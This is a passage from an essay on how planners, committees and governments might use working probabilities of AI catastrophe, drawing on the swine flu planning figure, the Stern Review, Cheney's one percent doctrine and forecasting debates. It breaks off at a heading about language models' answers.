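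An alternative to the cautious rule is the *unanimity rule*, under which one option is better than another only if it is better at every probability in the set. It recommends the stronger precaution in all three rows. It rejects the weaker one in the first two rows and leaves it undecided in the last. A planner who uses this rule will never act on a judgement held with too little confidence, but may be left without an answer when the stakes are highest.

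People often object that the cautious rule considers only the worst case. Hill replies that it does so only when the stakes justify it, and that a narrower set of probabilities will do for small decisions. That is a good reply for bets of a few dollars, but it helps less with decisions about human extinction, which may always require the widest set. If that set ran from 0 to 100%, the rule would approve any precaution that would be worth taking if catastrophe were certain. The result is nearly the same for the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] if the set includes every probability the evidence leaves open, because the planner then has to evaluate precautions at 99.7%.

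The rule also doesn't always favour precautions. As with the researcher's pension, an option's worst case can be at the lowest probability of catastrophe in the range. For instance, if halting AI research would cause many deaths by delaying new medicines, the worst case for a halt may be that AI would have been safe.

Other objections concern consistency. Elga's two bets on rain are a problem for the cautious rule, because someone with a range of 10 to 80% will refuse both and miss a certain $5. Hill's model lets people use a narrower range for such small sums, and if they narrowed it to 45%, for example, they would accept both bets. With millions at stake, they might still turn down a certain gain. Hill shows that people who follow the model won't accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, and argues that standard theory's failure to distinguish the two urns is a worse fault than any trouble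 with sequences of choices. Not everyone will agree, especially people who have to make a long series of related grants.

Hill's answer can also depend on how the planner divides up the decisions, much as the pignistic probability depended on how the planner divided up the outcomes. Suppose an agency can buy the weaker type of precaution for a thousand small programmes, each with a thousandth of the cost and the loss. It rejects them all if it treats each programme as a small decision and uses 8%, but buys them all if it treats them as one large decision and uses 3 to 30%. An agency could deal with this by settling in advance what counts as one decision, for instance by judging stakes by the annual budget.

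Finally, someone has to supply the sets, and Hill's paper doesn't cover how confidence should depend on evidence. A planner who couldn't defend 10% may find it no easier to defend a range of 5 to 15% nested inside one of 3 to 30%. The sets might come from a panel. Hill compares them to a scientific community, with leading scientists at the centre and wider circles around them. A judgement deserves more confidence if a wider circle shares it, but with AI risk it is hard to say who belongs at the centre.

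### When the range falls on both sides

Before choosing any of these methods for the weaker precaution, the planner should work out how much they could lose by choosing wrongly. If the probability of catastrophe is 3%, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.15 and costs 1, so buying it wastes 0.85. If the probability is 30%, it prevents an expected loss of 1.5, so declining it forgoes a net gain of 0.5. A wrong choice therefore loses at most 0.85 in expectation, and it would be foolish to pay a panel of experts 2 to narrow the range. Caution can favor either choice. Under Hill's cautious rule with the widest set, the planner would buy the precaution. Someone who wanted to keep the largest possible mistake small would decline it, because wrongly declining loses 0.5 and wrongly buying loses 0.85.

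Sometimes this check nearly settles the decision. With malaria nets as the alternative, the stronger precaution cost 2 and broke even at 4%. Buying it wastes 0.5 if the probability is 3%, and declining it forgoes 13 if the probability is 30%. The planner should buy it unless 3% seems at least 26 times as likely as 30%, and can judge that without an exact figure for the probability.

If the planner does need a number, the obvious choice is a midpoint, which can be calculated in several ways. The ordinary average of 3% and 30% is 16.5%. The geometric mean, which treats a doubling of the probability as equally important anywhere in the range, is 9.5%. Averaging the odds in the same way gives 10.3%. All three are below 20%, so the planner can reject the weaker precaution without deciding which average is best. If a precaution broke even at 12%, the planner would buy it using the ordinary average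 but not using either of the others. The planner should choose the type of average before seeing which answer it gives. The ordinary average is appropriate if the two ends seem equally likely to be right, and it is the one that matters for expected costs. The others give more weight to the low end, so the planner needs a reason to think the low end more likely before using them.

The methods suit different planners. A small foundation that makes many similar grants has little use for nested sets. It could adopt 10% for the year, calculate each grant's break-even probability, and look again only at grants that break even between 3 and 30%. For the rest, choosing 10% over another figure in that range doesn't change the decision. A government department that takes evidence from experts and answers to the public has more reason to use Hill's model, because it shows which part of a decision came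 from the experts and which from the minister. That reason holds even allowing for the objection that no such estimates can justify policy. Triplets are most useful earlier, when someone is interviewing the experts and wants to know whether "10%" comes from evidence or from the lack of it. A pignistic probability is a last resort for a planner who has a triplet and an agreed list of outcomes but must enter a single number on a form.

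## Working probabilities in public policy

Governments act on AI through committees, agencies and ministries. It is unclear whether such bodies can have credences, but they can adopt premises. If a budget committee formally records that it will plan on a 10% probability of catastrophe, its staff must draw up the budget on that basis, even if none of them would put the probability at 10%. Governments were using figures this way long before anyone asked for a probability of AI catastrophe, and some of those figures caused problems.

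### What a committee can accept

Cohen doubts that organisations believe anything, because he ties belief to feeling. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman quote his argument that an organisation can put what it accepts into words but has no body chemistry to give it feelings. Cohen thinks that people who say a nation believes something normally mean that most of its members or official representatives do.

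Gilbert and Pilchman reject this last claim. In their example, Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees in order to be agreeable. When Fred then grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to speak correctly for the pair, whatever either of them privately thinks. On Margaret Gilbert's account, a group believes something when its members have jointly committed to believing it "as a body", which means speaking and acting as a single believer would in the relevant settings. No member can cancel the commitment alone, and the others may rebuke a member who contradicts it when speaking for the group, but any member can still express doubt as an individual.

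Suppose a policy panel adopts 10% as its planning figure for the probability of AI catastrophe. A member who personally puts the probability at 1% can say so in a newspaper column under her own name. If she briefs a minister on the panel's behalf, she should use the 10% figure or make clear that she is departing from it.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a group view is a belief. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, calls those who say it is "believers" and those who say it is acceptance "rejectionists". Wray (2001), a rejectionist, argues in *Collective belief and acceptance* that groups adopt these views as a means to their goals. If we call the views beliefs, groups will seem to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. For example, a committee might raise its figure from 5% to 10% because a neighbouring ministry uses 10%. This is a sensible way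 to choose a premise if the two have to share a plan, though it would be a silly way to form a belief.

Gilbert and Pilchman reply that only the one who accepts a claim can will that acceptance. They imagine six strangers in a train compartment. One says that it is far too stuffy, and the others murmur agreement. The six now have a collective view, but no group existed beforehand that could have willed it. This objection may hold for groups that form only when their members come to share a view, but a budget committee exists before it votes on a figure. Gilbert and Pilchman allow that an established group can resolve to hold a view, and give the example of a demoralised philosophy department that agrees it needs to believe it is one of the best in the world. A figure that a committee formally adopts is therefore a clear case of acceptance, whether or not the objection succeeds for the train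 passengers.

Even when nobody compromises, a committee can arrive at a figure that none of its members holds. Gilbert and Pilchman mention Philip Pettit's work on voting procedures that have this effect. Suppose three members each estimate the chance that AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that safeguards will then fail. If the committee takes the median answer to each question and multiplies the two, the result may differ from every member's own estimate of the combined risk.

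| | AI becomes capable of it | Safeguards then fail | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Member B | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Member C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Committee | 50% | 20% | 10% |

The committee can explain every step that led to 10%, although nobody on it believes that figure. If it had taken the median of the members' final answers instead, it would have got 9%.

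Cohen (1991), in *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?*, asks which of the two a verdict should report. The case for acceptance is that jurors cannot choose what convinces them but can choose whether to convict, and the law requires them to disregard some of what they have heard. The case for belief is that no defendant should go to prison on the verdict of jurors who do not think she is guilty. Both points seem right because they apply to different verdicts. A juror may properly acquit someone she believes guilty if the admissible evidence is too weak, but it would be a scandal for her to convict someone she believes innocent. Officials are in a similarly awkward position when they impose a burden on people because of a premise they do not believe.

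### The swine flu figure

British emergency planners prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario". In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, an independent review for the four UK governments, Hine (2010) explains that planning assumptions describe the kind and scale of challenge organisations should be ready for, and are not necessarily predictions. Hine reports that the worst case for pandemic flu was that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die. In a country of about 60 million, that is 750,000 deaths.

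Not every planner used that figure. In a planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials asked local planners to aim to cope with up to 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths, perhaps half of them within three weeks. Anything like 750,000 deaths would require national support. The lower figure reflects what a local authority could practicably prepare for, as well as what a virus might do. This is acceptance in a context, in which planners use different premises for different jobs. Such premises can also mislead. Hine thought it would be unsatisfactory if the national plan implied that the country could cope with many thousands more deaths than it was equipped to handle, and asked ministers to decide how many deaths to plan for.

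The H1N1 virus, or swine flu, reached Britain in April 2009. On 16 July, when it had killed 29 people there, Liam Donaldson, the chief medical officer for England, cited a new worst case of 65,000 deaths. Management in Practice's *Swine flu death toll in UK “could reach 65,000”* (2009) reported that the health service was preparing for 30% of people to become infected, and StrategicRISK's *But British public told not to panic* gave the assumed death rate as 0.35%. In a population of about 62 million, those rates give 65,000 deaths.

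According to Hine, Donaldson took great care to explain that 65,000 deaths was a figure to plan against and not a prediction. Some journalists passed this on. *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu* (Laurance, 2009) had the words "worst case scenario" just below the headline. StrategicRISK called the figure both a "forecasted death toll" and a worst-case scenario in the same sentence. The bacteriologist Hugh Pennington heard Donaldson qualify the figure on television. "But the number, not the caveat, got the publicity," Pennington wrote in *Swine Flu and the Media*. The impression spread that the government was predicting 65,000 deaths. By 18 March 2010, the known total was 457.

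The low toll does not show that 65,000 was a bad planning figure, since a worst case should seldom come true. But Hine found that people were uneasy about how officials had calculated it. The officials had used the reasonable worst value for every quantity, and all of those values together were much less likely than any one of them. Bratman's builder did the same with the subcontractors' top prices, but the officials also announced their figure on television. Hine thought that the phrase "reasonable worst case" made a very unlikely outcome sound fairly likely.

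The public also had no other figure. Once the first wave had supplied enough data, the government's modellers forecast the second wave very accurately, but officials never used those forecasts publicly because attention was still on the planning assumptions. People kept hearing about a worst case while seeing a mild disease around them, and Hine thought this gap put the government's credibility at risk. She recommended that a working group review how officials calculate planning scenarios and use them in public, that scientific advisers publish their forecasts regularly, and that health departments reconsider the phrase "reasonable worst case". A government that plans for AI with a working probability could follow the same advice by publishing its best estimate next to the planning figure, or saying plainly that it has none. Even with explanations as careful as Donaldson's, some people who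 rely on the planning figure may not realise that it is only a premise.

Several people told Hine that it had been hard to switch from a plan for a severe pandemic to a more proportionate response. Ministers decided on 11 May to buy vaccine for the whole population before officials had set out all the options. The scientific advice about coverage dated from 2007 and concerned a stockpile against bird flu. Hine did not criticise the ministers, and compared the purchase to insurance against a virus that might have become severe. Williams (2010) reported that the whole response cost £1.2 billion, more than half of it spent in anticipation of a pandemic. Hine judged the response proportionate, but recommended that early in any future pandemic ministers make a conscious choice between committing resources for the worst case and acting on the most likely outcome while watching for changes.

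None of these worst cases is a probability. A planner who accepts that 65,000 people will die can work out how many intensive-care beds the country would need. To decide whether those beds are a better use of money than flood defences, the planner also needs to know how likely such a pandemic is.

### The yearly chance of extinction in the Stern Review

The Stern Review (2006), which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government, used a working probability of human extinction to assess how much people should pay now to limit climate change. Much of the benefit would go to people not yet born, so the answer depended on how much weight their welfare should get. Stern held that welfare does not matter less just because it comes later, and that the only good reason to discount it was that something other than climate change might wipe out humanity before those people were born.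 The review therefore set its discount rate for future welfare equal to a yearly probability of extinction, which it put at 0.1%.

At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%. The review said this seemed high, because humanity would probably not have lasted so long if the danger had always been so great, but it used the figure anyway. This is a clear example, in a government report, of accepting a probability without believing it.

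This was reasonable because the exact figure made little difference to the calculation. With a yearly rate of 0.1%, welfare a hundred years from now gets about 90% of the weight of welfare today. Halving the rate would raise this to 95%, and setting it to zero would raise it to 100%. Using 1.5%, as the economist William Nordhaus did in his climate models, would lower it to 22%. Nordhaus chose that rate to fit the interest rates people actually pay and receive, not because he thought humanity had a 1.5% chance of dying out each year. The dispute was therefore about whether to count future people equally, which no research into extinction could have settled.

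The Treasury's guidance on public spending, the *Green Book*, has used a much higher allowance for catastrophic risk of 1% a year, which compounds to 63% over a century. But that allowance covers any event that would wipe out the returns from a project, including events that kill no one, such as new technology making the project obsolete.

Stern's figure looked like a forecast when it was quoted outside its calculation. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, cited it in a report on catastrophic risks. *The Atlantic* then reported that the average American was more than five times likelier to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The arithmetic was correct, but the 9.5% it used was an assumption about discounting that the review itself had called high.

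### The one percent doctrine

In 2006 the journalist Ron Suskind reported how Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, had reacted in November 2001 to the possibility that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon. If there was a 1% chance of this, Cheney said, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. He added that this was not about analysis. He was therefore asking the government to accept that the weapon existed, without asking anyone to believe it.

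A government that treats small chances as certainties loses the information it needs to compare one risk with another. For example, it might face three threats, each of which it could remove at a cost of 50.

| Threat | Probability | Loss | Expected loss prevented | Loss prevented if 1% counts as certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| B | 20% | 600 | 120 | 600 |
| C | 0.9% | 20,000 | 180 | Not counted |

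Judging by expected loss, the government should deal with C first, then B, and should leave A alone because removing it costs five times as much as it is worth. A government that treats every chance of 1% or more as certain, and ignores smaller ones, will start with A, go on to B and never get to C. If it has money for only one countermeasure, it will prevent an expected loss of 10 when it could have prevented 180. New intelligence won't help either, because if the probability of A rises from 1% to 60%, the last column stays the same, since the government already treats A as certain.

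The response may be dangerous too. If a military strike to remove A has a 2% chance of starting a war, the doctrine requires the government to treat that war as certain and so to call off the strike, which the doctrine also requires. Officials can avoid this contradiction only by applying the rule to the enemy's actions but not their own.

Worst-case planning for a pandemic also treats an unlikely event as given, but it does so to work out what a response would require. Cheney's rule applied the same assumption to the decision whether to act, which should depend on how likely the event is.

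### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids Cheney's mistake, but it needs a probability that a government can defend. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that there is one for AI. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event is enough like extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers do this for large asteroid impacts, whose frequency they estimate from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how governments will manage it. The third is to ask people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

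Experts disagree widely about the probability of AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament that compared experts with superforecasters, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good record on other questions cannot show which forecasters to trust about rare disasters. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, so she could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under a standard scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better.

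That number assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concerned events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Scoring can therefore detect exaggeration of small risks in principle. But the conclusion still holds, because nobody has 1,000 settled questions that resemble extinction by AI.

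Critics suspect that published p(doom) figures are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or forecasting, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment in the safety community. They also complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. This complaint is less damaging to a working probability if officials use the number in calculations that affect a budget.

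Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A policymaker who restricts what people may do has to give reasons, whereas someone who publishes odds on a horse race does not, because anyone can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a ban on openly releasing AI models, which would greatly burden some companies and researchers and hardly affect anyone else. Those burdened could fairly ask why they should make that sacrifice for a guess. They do not object to companies or other private bodies using forecasts of AI catastrophe, so the argument applies to a ministry but not to the foundation that divides its money using the 10% figure.

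One forecaster replied that everybody who discusses AI policy relies on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one, since people understand such words very differently. Forecasts can also be useful for events with few precedents. The website Metaculus, which combines many people's predictions, put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. Changes in a forecast can be informative even when its level is doubtful. If a sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from one in a million to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled attack on the power grid, a government knows to watch for such attacks.

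The Ukraine forecast is a good case for asking forecasters about AI, but a weaker defence of the extinction figures, because there have been many invasions and everyone learned within weeks whether the forecast was any good. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasting in geopolitics and recommend it for AI milestones.

A reader who commented on their essay raised a more serious objection, asking whether the inability to estimate the risk also means that nobody can say it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They also argue that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about how a policy would change the probability. They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". The reader asked why the policies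 should not also be helpful if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That principle is respectable for bans but too strict as a test for all policy. A monitoring programme might cost 10 and have side benefits worth 9, such as catching ordinary software faults, leaving a net cost of 1. If it removed a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000, it would break even when the probability of that catastrophe was 1%. But the programme isn't worth its net cost if the risk is negligible, so a government that followed their advice would reject it even if every adviser put the probability above 2%. In effect, the government would be using a working probability of zero, which it would also need to justify.

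Another reader raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. The break-even calculation needs the probability of catastrophe without the policy. Climate change has a fairly clear baseline, in which people go on burning fuel. But AI companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of developing a product people will buy, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. A ministry that adopts a working probability should therefore specify which safety efforts it takes for granted.

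### Whether calling it a premise helps

A government might try to meet the objection about legitimacy by presenting its figure as a working probability, so that it no longer claims knowledge it lacks. A minister could tell a company, "We don't know how likely a catastrophe is. We used 5% for this decision, and we would have decided the same way at any figure above 2%." The company could check that threshold and dispute the rule's costs or benefits. Economists argued with Stern about his discount rate in much the same way, because he had explained what it was for.

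Calling the figure a working probability rather than a belief can also make things worse. If it is wrong to restrict people because of a belief they could reasonably reject, it seems no better to restrict them because of a premise that officials don't believe. A researcher forbidden to release a model on that basis is rather like a defendant convicted by jurors who were not persuaded of his guilt. An official who doesn't have to defend a figure as an estimate may also choose whichever one supports the policy she already wanted. She need not be embarrassed by later evidence against it, since she never claimed it was true.

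Whether the label helps depends on whether the policy would change if the government chose a different credible estimate. If every credible estimate is above the break-even probability, the figure is only a convenience. The government can justify its policy by pointing to the whole range, and a citizen who thinks the figure should be 3% rather than 5% has no grounds for complaint. If credible estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability, the government has to explain why it chose a figure on one side, and calling the figure a premise doesn't explain that. The choice is then partly a judgement about how much the public should pay for caution. Elected ministers should make that judgement openly, as they would under Hill's model, rather than leave it implicit in an expert panel's figure.

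What the government does with the figure also matters. Ministers bought enough swine flu vaccine for everyone on a worst-case premise, but they did not force anyone to take it. The public shared the cost, about £19 per person for the entire response. Spending public money on AI safety research is similar. A ban on releasing models needs a stronger justification because it concentrates the burden on a few people and takes away a freedom. A working probability within a wide and disputed range probably doesn't justify such a ban unless the ban would also be worthwhile near the bottom of the range.

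### AI laws, company frameworks and economic models

The main AI rules of 2025 avoided the problem by specifying harms or capabilities rather than a probability of catastrophe. California's SB 53, which became law that September, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It does not quantify "material". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July, companies are asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but may do so in words. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a large panel of experts wrote for some 30 governments and published in January, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI and gives no figure of its own.

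Company frameworks take a similar approach. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards once a model reaches certain capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The framework that Elon Musk's company xAI published in August 2025 contains numbers, including a limit on how often a model may lie in a test of honesty, but that limit applies to a rate the company can measure, not to the probability of a disaster.

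A policy decision can depend on a probability that nobody states. Suppose a law requires safeguards that cost a company $50 million a year and would halve the chance of a $1 billion incident. The safeguards break even if that chance would otherwise be 10% a year. A legislature that passes the law only for those savings is acting as if the chance were at least 10%. It might have other reasons, such as the value of the lives at stake, but a written figure would let voters see which assumption the law depends on.

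The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US policymakers commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per head. The 1% is a supposition here, but it would become a working probability if a finance ministry used it to set a budget. The $100,000 is the value of removing the entire risk, which few programmes could do.

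An earlier paper by Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), shows how much the best policy can depend on assumptions other than the working probability. In one version of its model, AI makes people 10% richer every year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and society can stop using it at any time. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, society should keep using AI for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%, even though the working probability is still 1% a year.

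## Keeping the number within its purpose

Stern chose his extinction figure to set a discount rate, but a magazine later used it in a comparison with car crashes, though no one lied about it. Planners can also misuse a working probability that they adopted themselves. They may multiply it by several other assumptions without noticing how unlikely the combination is, or use it for so long that it starts to feel true.

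### Combining it with other assumptions

Suppose a research group has a plan that can succeed only if powerful AI arrives after 2035, the leading companies agree to share their safety methods, and a technique for reading a model's internal workings still works on much larger models. The group gives each premise a probability of one third. Each is plausible enough that whenever it comes up at a meeting, somebody suggests assuming it. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three hold is 1/27, or about 4%.

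Say the plan costs 30 and does good worth 500 if it works. Its expected benefit is 500/27, or 18.5, so the group shouldn't go ahead. But a member who takes two of the premises for granted and doubts only the third will get 500/3, or 167, more than five times the cost. Each member might doubt a different premise, and all of them would approve the plan.

The premises may not be independent. Even if each has a probability of one third, the probability of all three could be anywhere from zero, if the companies would share their methods only in the panic of an early arrival, to 33%, if the premises always held or failed together. The group therefore needs to estimate the probability of each premise *given* the ones before it. Perhaps a late arrival leaves more time to negotiate, which raises the second probability to a half, and shared methods would improve the technique, which raises the third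 to two thirds. The combined probability is then 1/9, the expected benefit is about 56, and the plan is worth its cost after all.

Multiplication can also make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. A sceptic might divide the path to catastrophe into six steps, give each a probability of 60%, and conclude that the total risk is below 5%. But the later steps are probably more likely if the first has happened. If the first step stays at 60% and each later step has a probability of 90% given the steps before it, the total is about 35%.

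Cautious premises also compound, as they did when the swine flu planners used the worst reasonable value for every quantity. Suppose a planner's best estimates are that the probability of catastrophe is 4%, the loss would be 500, and a precaution would remove 2.5% of the risk. The precaution's expected benefit is 0.5. To be safe, she accepts 10%, 1,000 and 5% instead. Each is at most two and a half times her estimate, but together they raise the expected benefit tenfold, to 5. A precaution that costs 2 now appears to return two and a half times its cost, although by her best estimates it would return only a quarter. If she wants a margin of safety, she should add it once, at the end, so that she can see how large it is.

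Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned against convenient assumptions in a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity". He thought humanity would probably not survive advanced AI. Some people reply to such pessimism that they should act as if their own scheme will work, because if it can't, everyone will die anyway. Yudkowsky answered that they have stopped planning for the real world and are planning for a more comfortable one. People who make one improbable assumption tend to make another, and the improbabilities multiply. The essay appeared on April Fool's Day, but Jeffrey Ladish recalls hearing Yudkowsky say basically all of it on other days too.

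Ladish defends a kind of conditional planning in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic, an "out" is a card that would win a game the player is otherwise going to lose. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the forty left in her deck, a 5% chance. She should play this turn as though she will draw one of them, just as the soldier could compare afternoon routes on the assumption that he would be alive to walk them. She isn't deluding herself about her chances, and she would be foolish to bet on winning at even odds.

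This seems to me a complete answer for the card player, who knows what is in her deck and has no other way to win. The research group is seldom in that position. It might have a less ambitious plan that depends on only one of the three premises and would produce a benefit of 100 if that premise held. The expected benefit of that plan is 33, against 18.5 for the ambitious one, but a group that had agreed to assume all three premises would never find this out. Ladish admits that playing to one's outs could encourage people to settle into comfortable improbabilities. The group can guard against this by writing the combined probability at the top of the plan and using it whenever it compares the plan with something else, while still assuming what it likes within the plan.

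### Coming to believe it

Someone who calculates with 10% every week and defends it whenever the budget comes up may end up thinking that 10% is about right. The best evidence that this could happen comes from people who have to argue for positions they did not choose.

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned each team to argue for or against it, and gave the teams 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked the debaters how likely they thought certain factual claims were. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one claim was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. The debaters also estimated the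 chance that their side would come first in at least half of the other rooms debating the same motion, a question that kept confidence in their own skill out of the answer. They could earn money for accurate answers to both kinds of question.

Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers to factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, they were 7 percentage points apart on those questions, each leaning towards the facts that suited its case, and 6 points apart on which side would win. The debate did little to bring them together. An hour later, the gaps were about 5 points on the factual questions and 8 on which side would win, even though the debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. The next day, four fifths of that gap on factual questions remained.

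Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. On factual questions, the gap was about 4 points for the more experienced debaters and 10 for the less experienced, but both groups were equally biased about which side would win. The competitions' judges predicted that the gaps at the online events would be 10 points for the factual questions and 8 for the winning side, and the true figures were 8 and 7. The debating community can predict this bias well and still has it, so a warning in a planning document is unlikely to remove it.

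The gaps were only about a fifth as large as the average effect in the laboratory studies that Schwardmann and colleagues reviewed. They also measure the distance between two opposing sides, which had moved about equally from the neutral judges' answers, so each side had moved 3 or 4 points. It isn't obvious how this applies to someone with a 5% credence in catastrophe, since the debaters' answers were mostly around the middle of the scale. Adding 3.6 points would raise the credence to 8.6%, but multiplying its odds by the factor that moves 50% to 53.6% would raise it only to 5.7%.

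No one in the study used a probability as a premise or argued that something was 10% likely. The debaters were trying to win, and part of the effect seems to have come from collecting more arguments for their own side and then not allowing for that imbalance. An analyst who types 10% into a spreadsheet has no opponent and collects no arguments. The director who has to defend the resulting budget to a sceptical board is much more like a debater, so I expect the director's opinion to drift rather than the analyst's.

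Anchoring may affect the analyst too. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, so knowing that a figure is arbitrary doesn't stop it from influencing an estimate.

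Few people knew the answer to this question, and participants gave their estimates moments after seeing the number. The experiment doesn't show that years of budgeting with 10% would shift a carefully worked-out credence. But many planners adopt a working number because they have no such credence, which puts them in much the same position as the people watching the wheel. An organisation can repeat the experiment by accident if it opens its annual review by asking whether the risk is higher or lower than 10%.

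One safeguard is to read the evidence before taking a side. In a 1995 mock trial run by Linda Babcock and colleagues, and included in a review by Schwardmann and colleagues, 94 participants negotiated a settlement in pairs. Some learned which side they were on before they read the case, and others only afterwards. Pairs who learned their sides before reading disagreed more about what would be fair and what a judge would award. Those who learned their sides afterwards had read the evidence with no reason to favour either party. A later replication found the same effect, about half as large on average.

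A planner should likewise write down a considered credence, or admit to having none, before choosing a working number. When the organisation reviews that number, it should collect new estimates before showing anyone the old figure, and at least one estimate should come from someone who has never had to defend that figure. If a director who wrote 4% two years ago now writes 9%, and can't name anything learned about AI in between, the working number has probably influenced the new estimate.

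### Becoming other people's evidence

People who repeat a figure outside the organization that produced it usually leave out the explanation. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites a chief strategist at a large investment research firm who told CNBC that it was 50/50 whether AI would destroy humanity by the middle of the century. The average viewer takes this as an estimate of how likely the event is, when the figure describes how confident the speaker is. A working probability doesn't even describe the speaker's confidence, but a viewer, or a person compiling a list of expert forecasts, can't tell it from an opinion.

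Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, illustrates what happens next with a jar of beans. If many people guess how many beans the jar contains, and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel out and the average will be good. Suppose the first person writes down 1,000. The second is an expert who is about to write 5,000, but sees the first guess and modestly writes 3,000 instead. The expert's guess may well have improved. But anyone who averages the two answers gets 2,000 instead of 3,000, because the first person's guess counts both on its own and as half of the expert's answer, which gives it three quarters of the total weight.

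Now suppose a shop assistant wrote 1,000 on the jar only because the delivery form required a number, not as a guess. The expert's modesty is then a mistake, and the average is even worse. The same thing happens when forecasters see a published working probability and politely move their estimates towards it.

Harms gives different figures for different purposes. In November 2025 he told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, that people who want to average opinions should ask for his inside view, the estimate from his own reasoning alone. People who want to predict how he will behave should ask for what he calls his outside view, an all-things-considered estimate that also allows for other people's opinions and his own fallibility. Harms fails whenever he tries to tell a detailed story in which superintelligence goes well without assuming a mysterious breakthrough,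 and in that sense his p(doom) is 100%. His all-things-considered figure, which he gave with some reluctance, is between 80 and 95% if the world continues on its present path.

Keeping inside views separate from all-things-considered views prevents double counting, but 100% is awkward to average. If a forecaster averages odds, as some do, a single contributor at 100% makes the result 100% whatever anyone else thinks. The figure also reflects a failure to imagine a good outcome, which is weaker than having shown that there isn't one. One reader of Harms's argument pointed out that an all-things-considered view contains more than other people's opinions. It may include the forecaster's own comparisons with earlier cases, such as what happened to the Neanderthals when they met modern humans. A survey of inside views alone would miss those comparisons. Harms agreed that he had been a bit sloppy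 about this.

He would rather people exchanged evidence than conclusions. He imagines Gloomer, a pessimist by temperament, who starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will die out in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising safety technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. He has found evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11, but if you ask for his p(doom), he will say 90%, which sounds like terrible news. A listener whose own credence was 10% and who averaged it with Gloomer's would go up to 50%. If she instead asked what he had learned, and found it as convincing as he did, she would go down to 1%.

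Asking the same question quickly shows when a number is a working one. Someone who has accepted 10% for a budget can explain why the budget needed a figure, but that explanation contains no evidence about AI, so it should not change a listener's estimate of the risk.

### Why language models answer 10%

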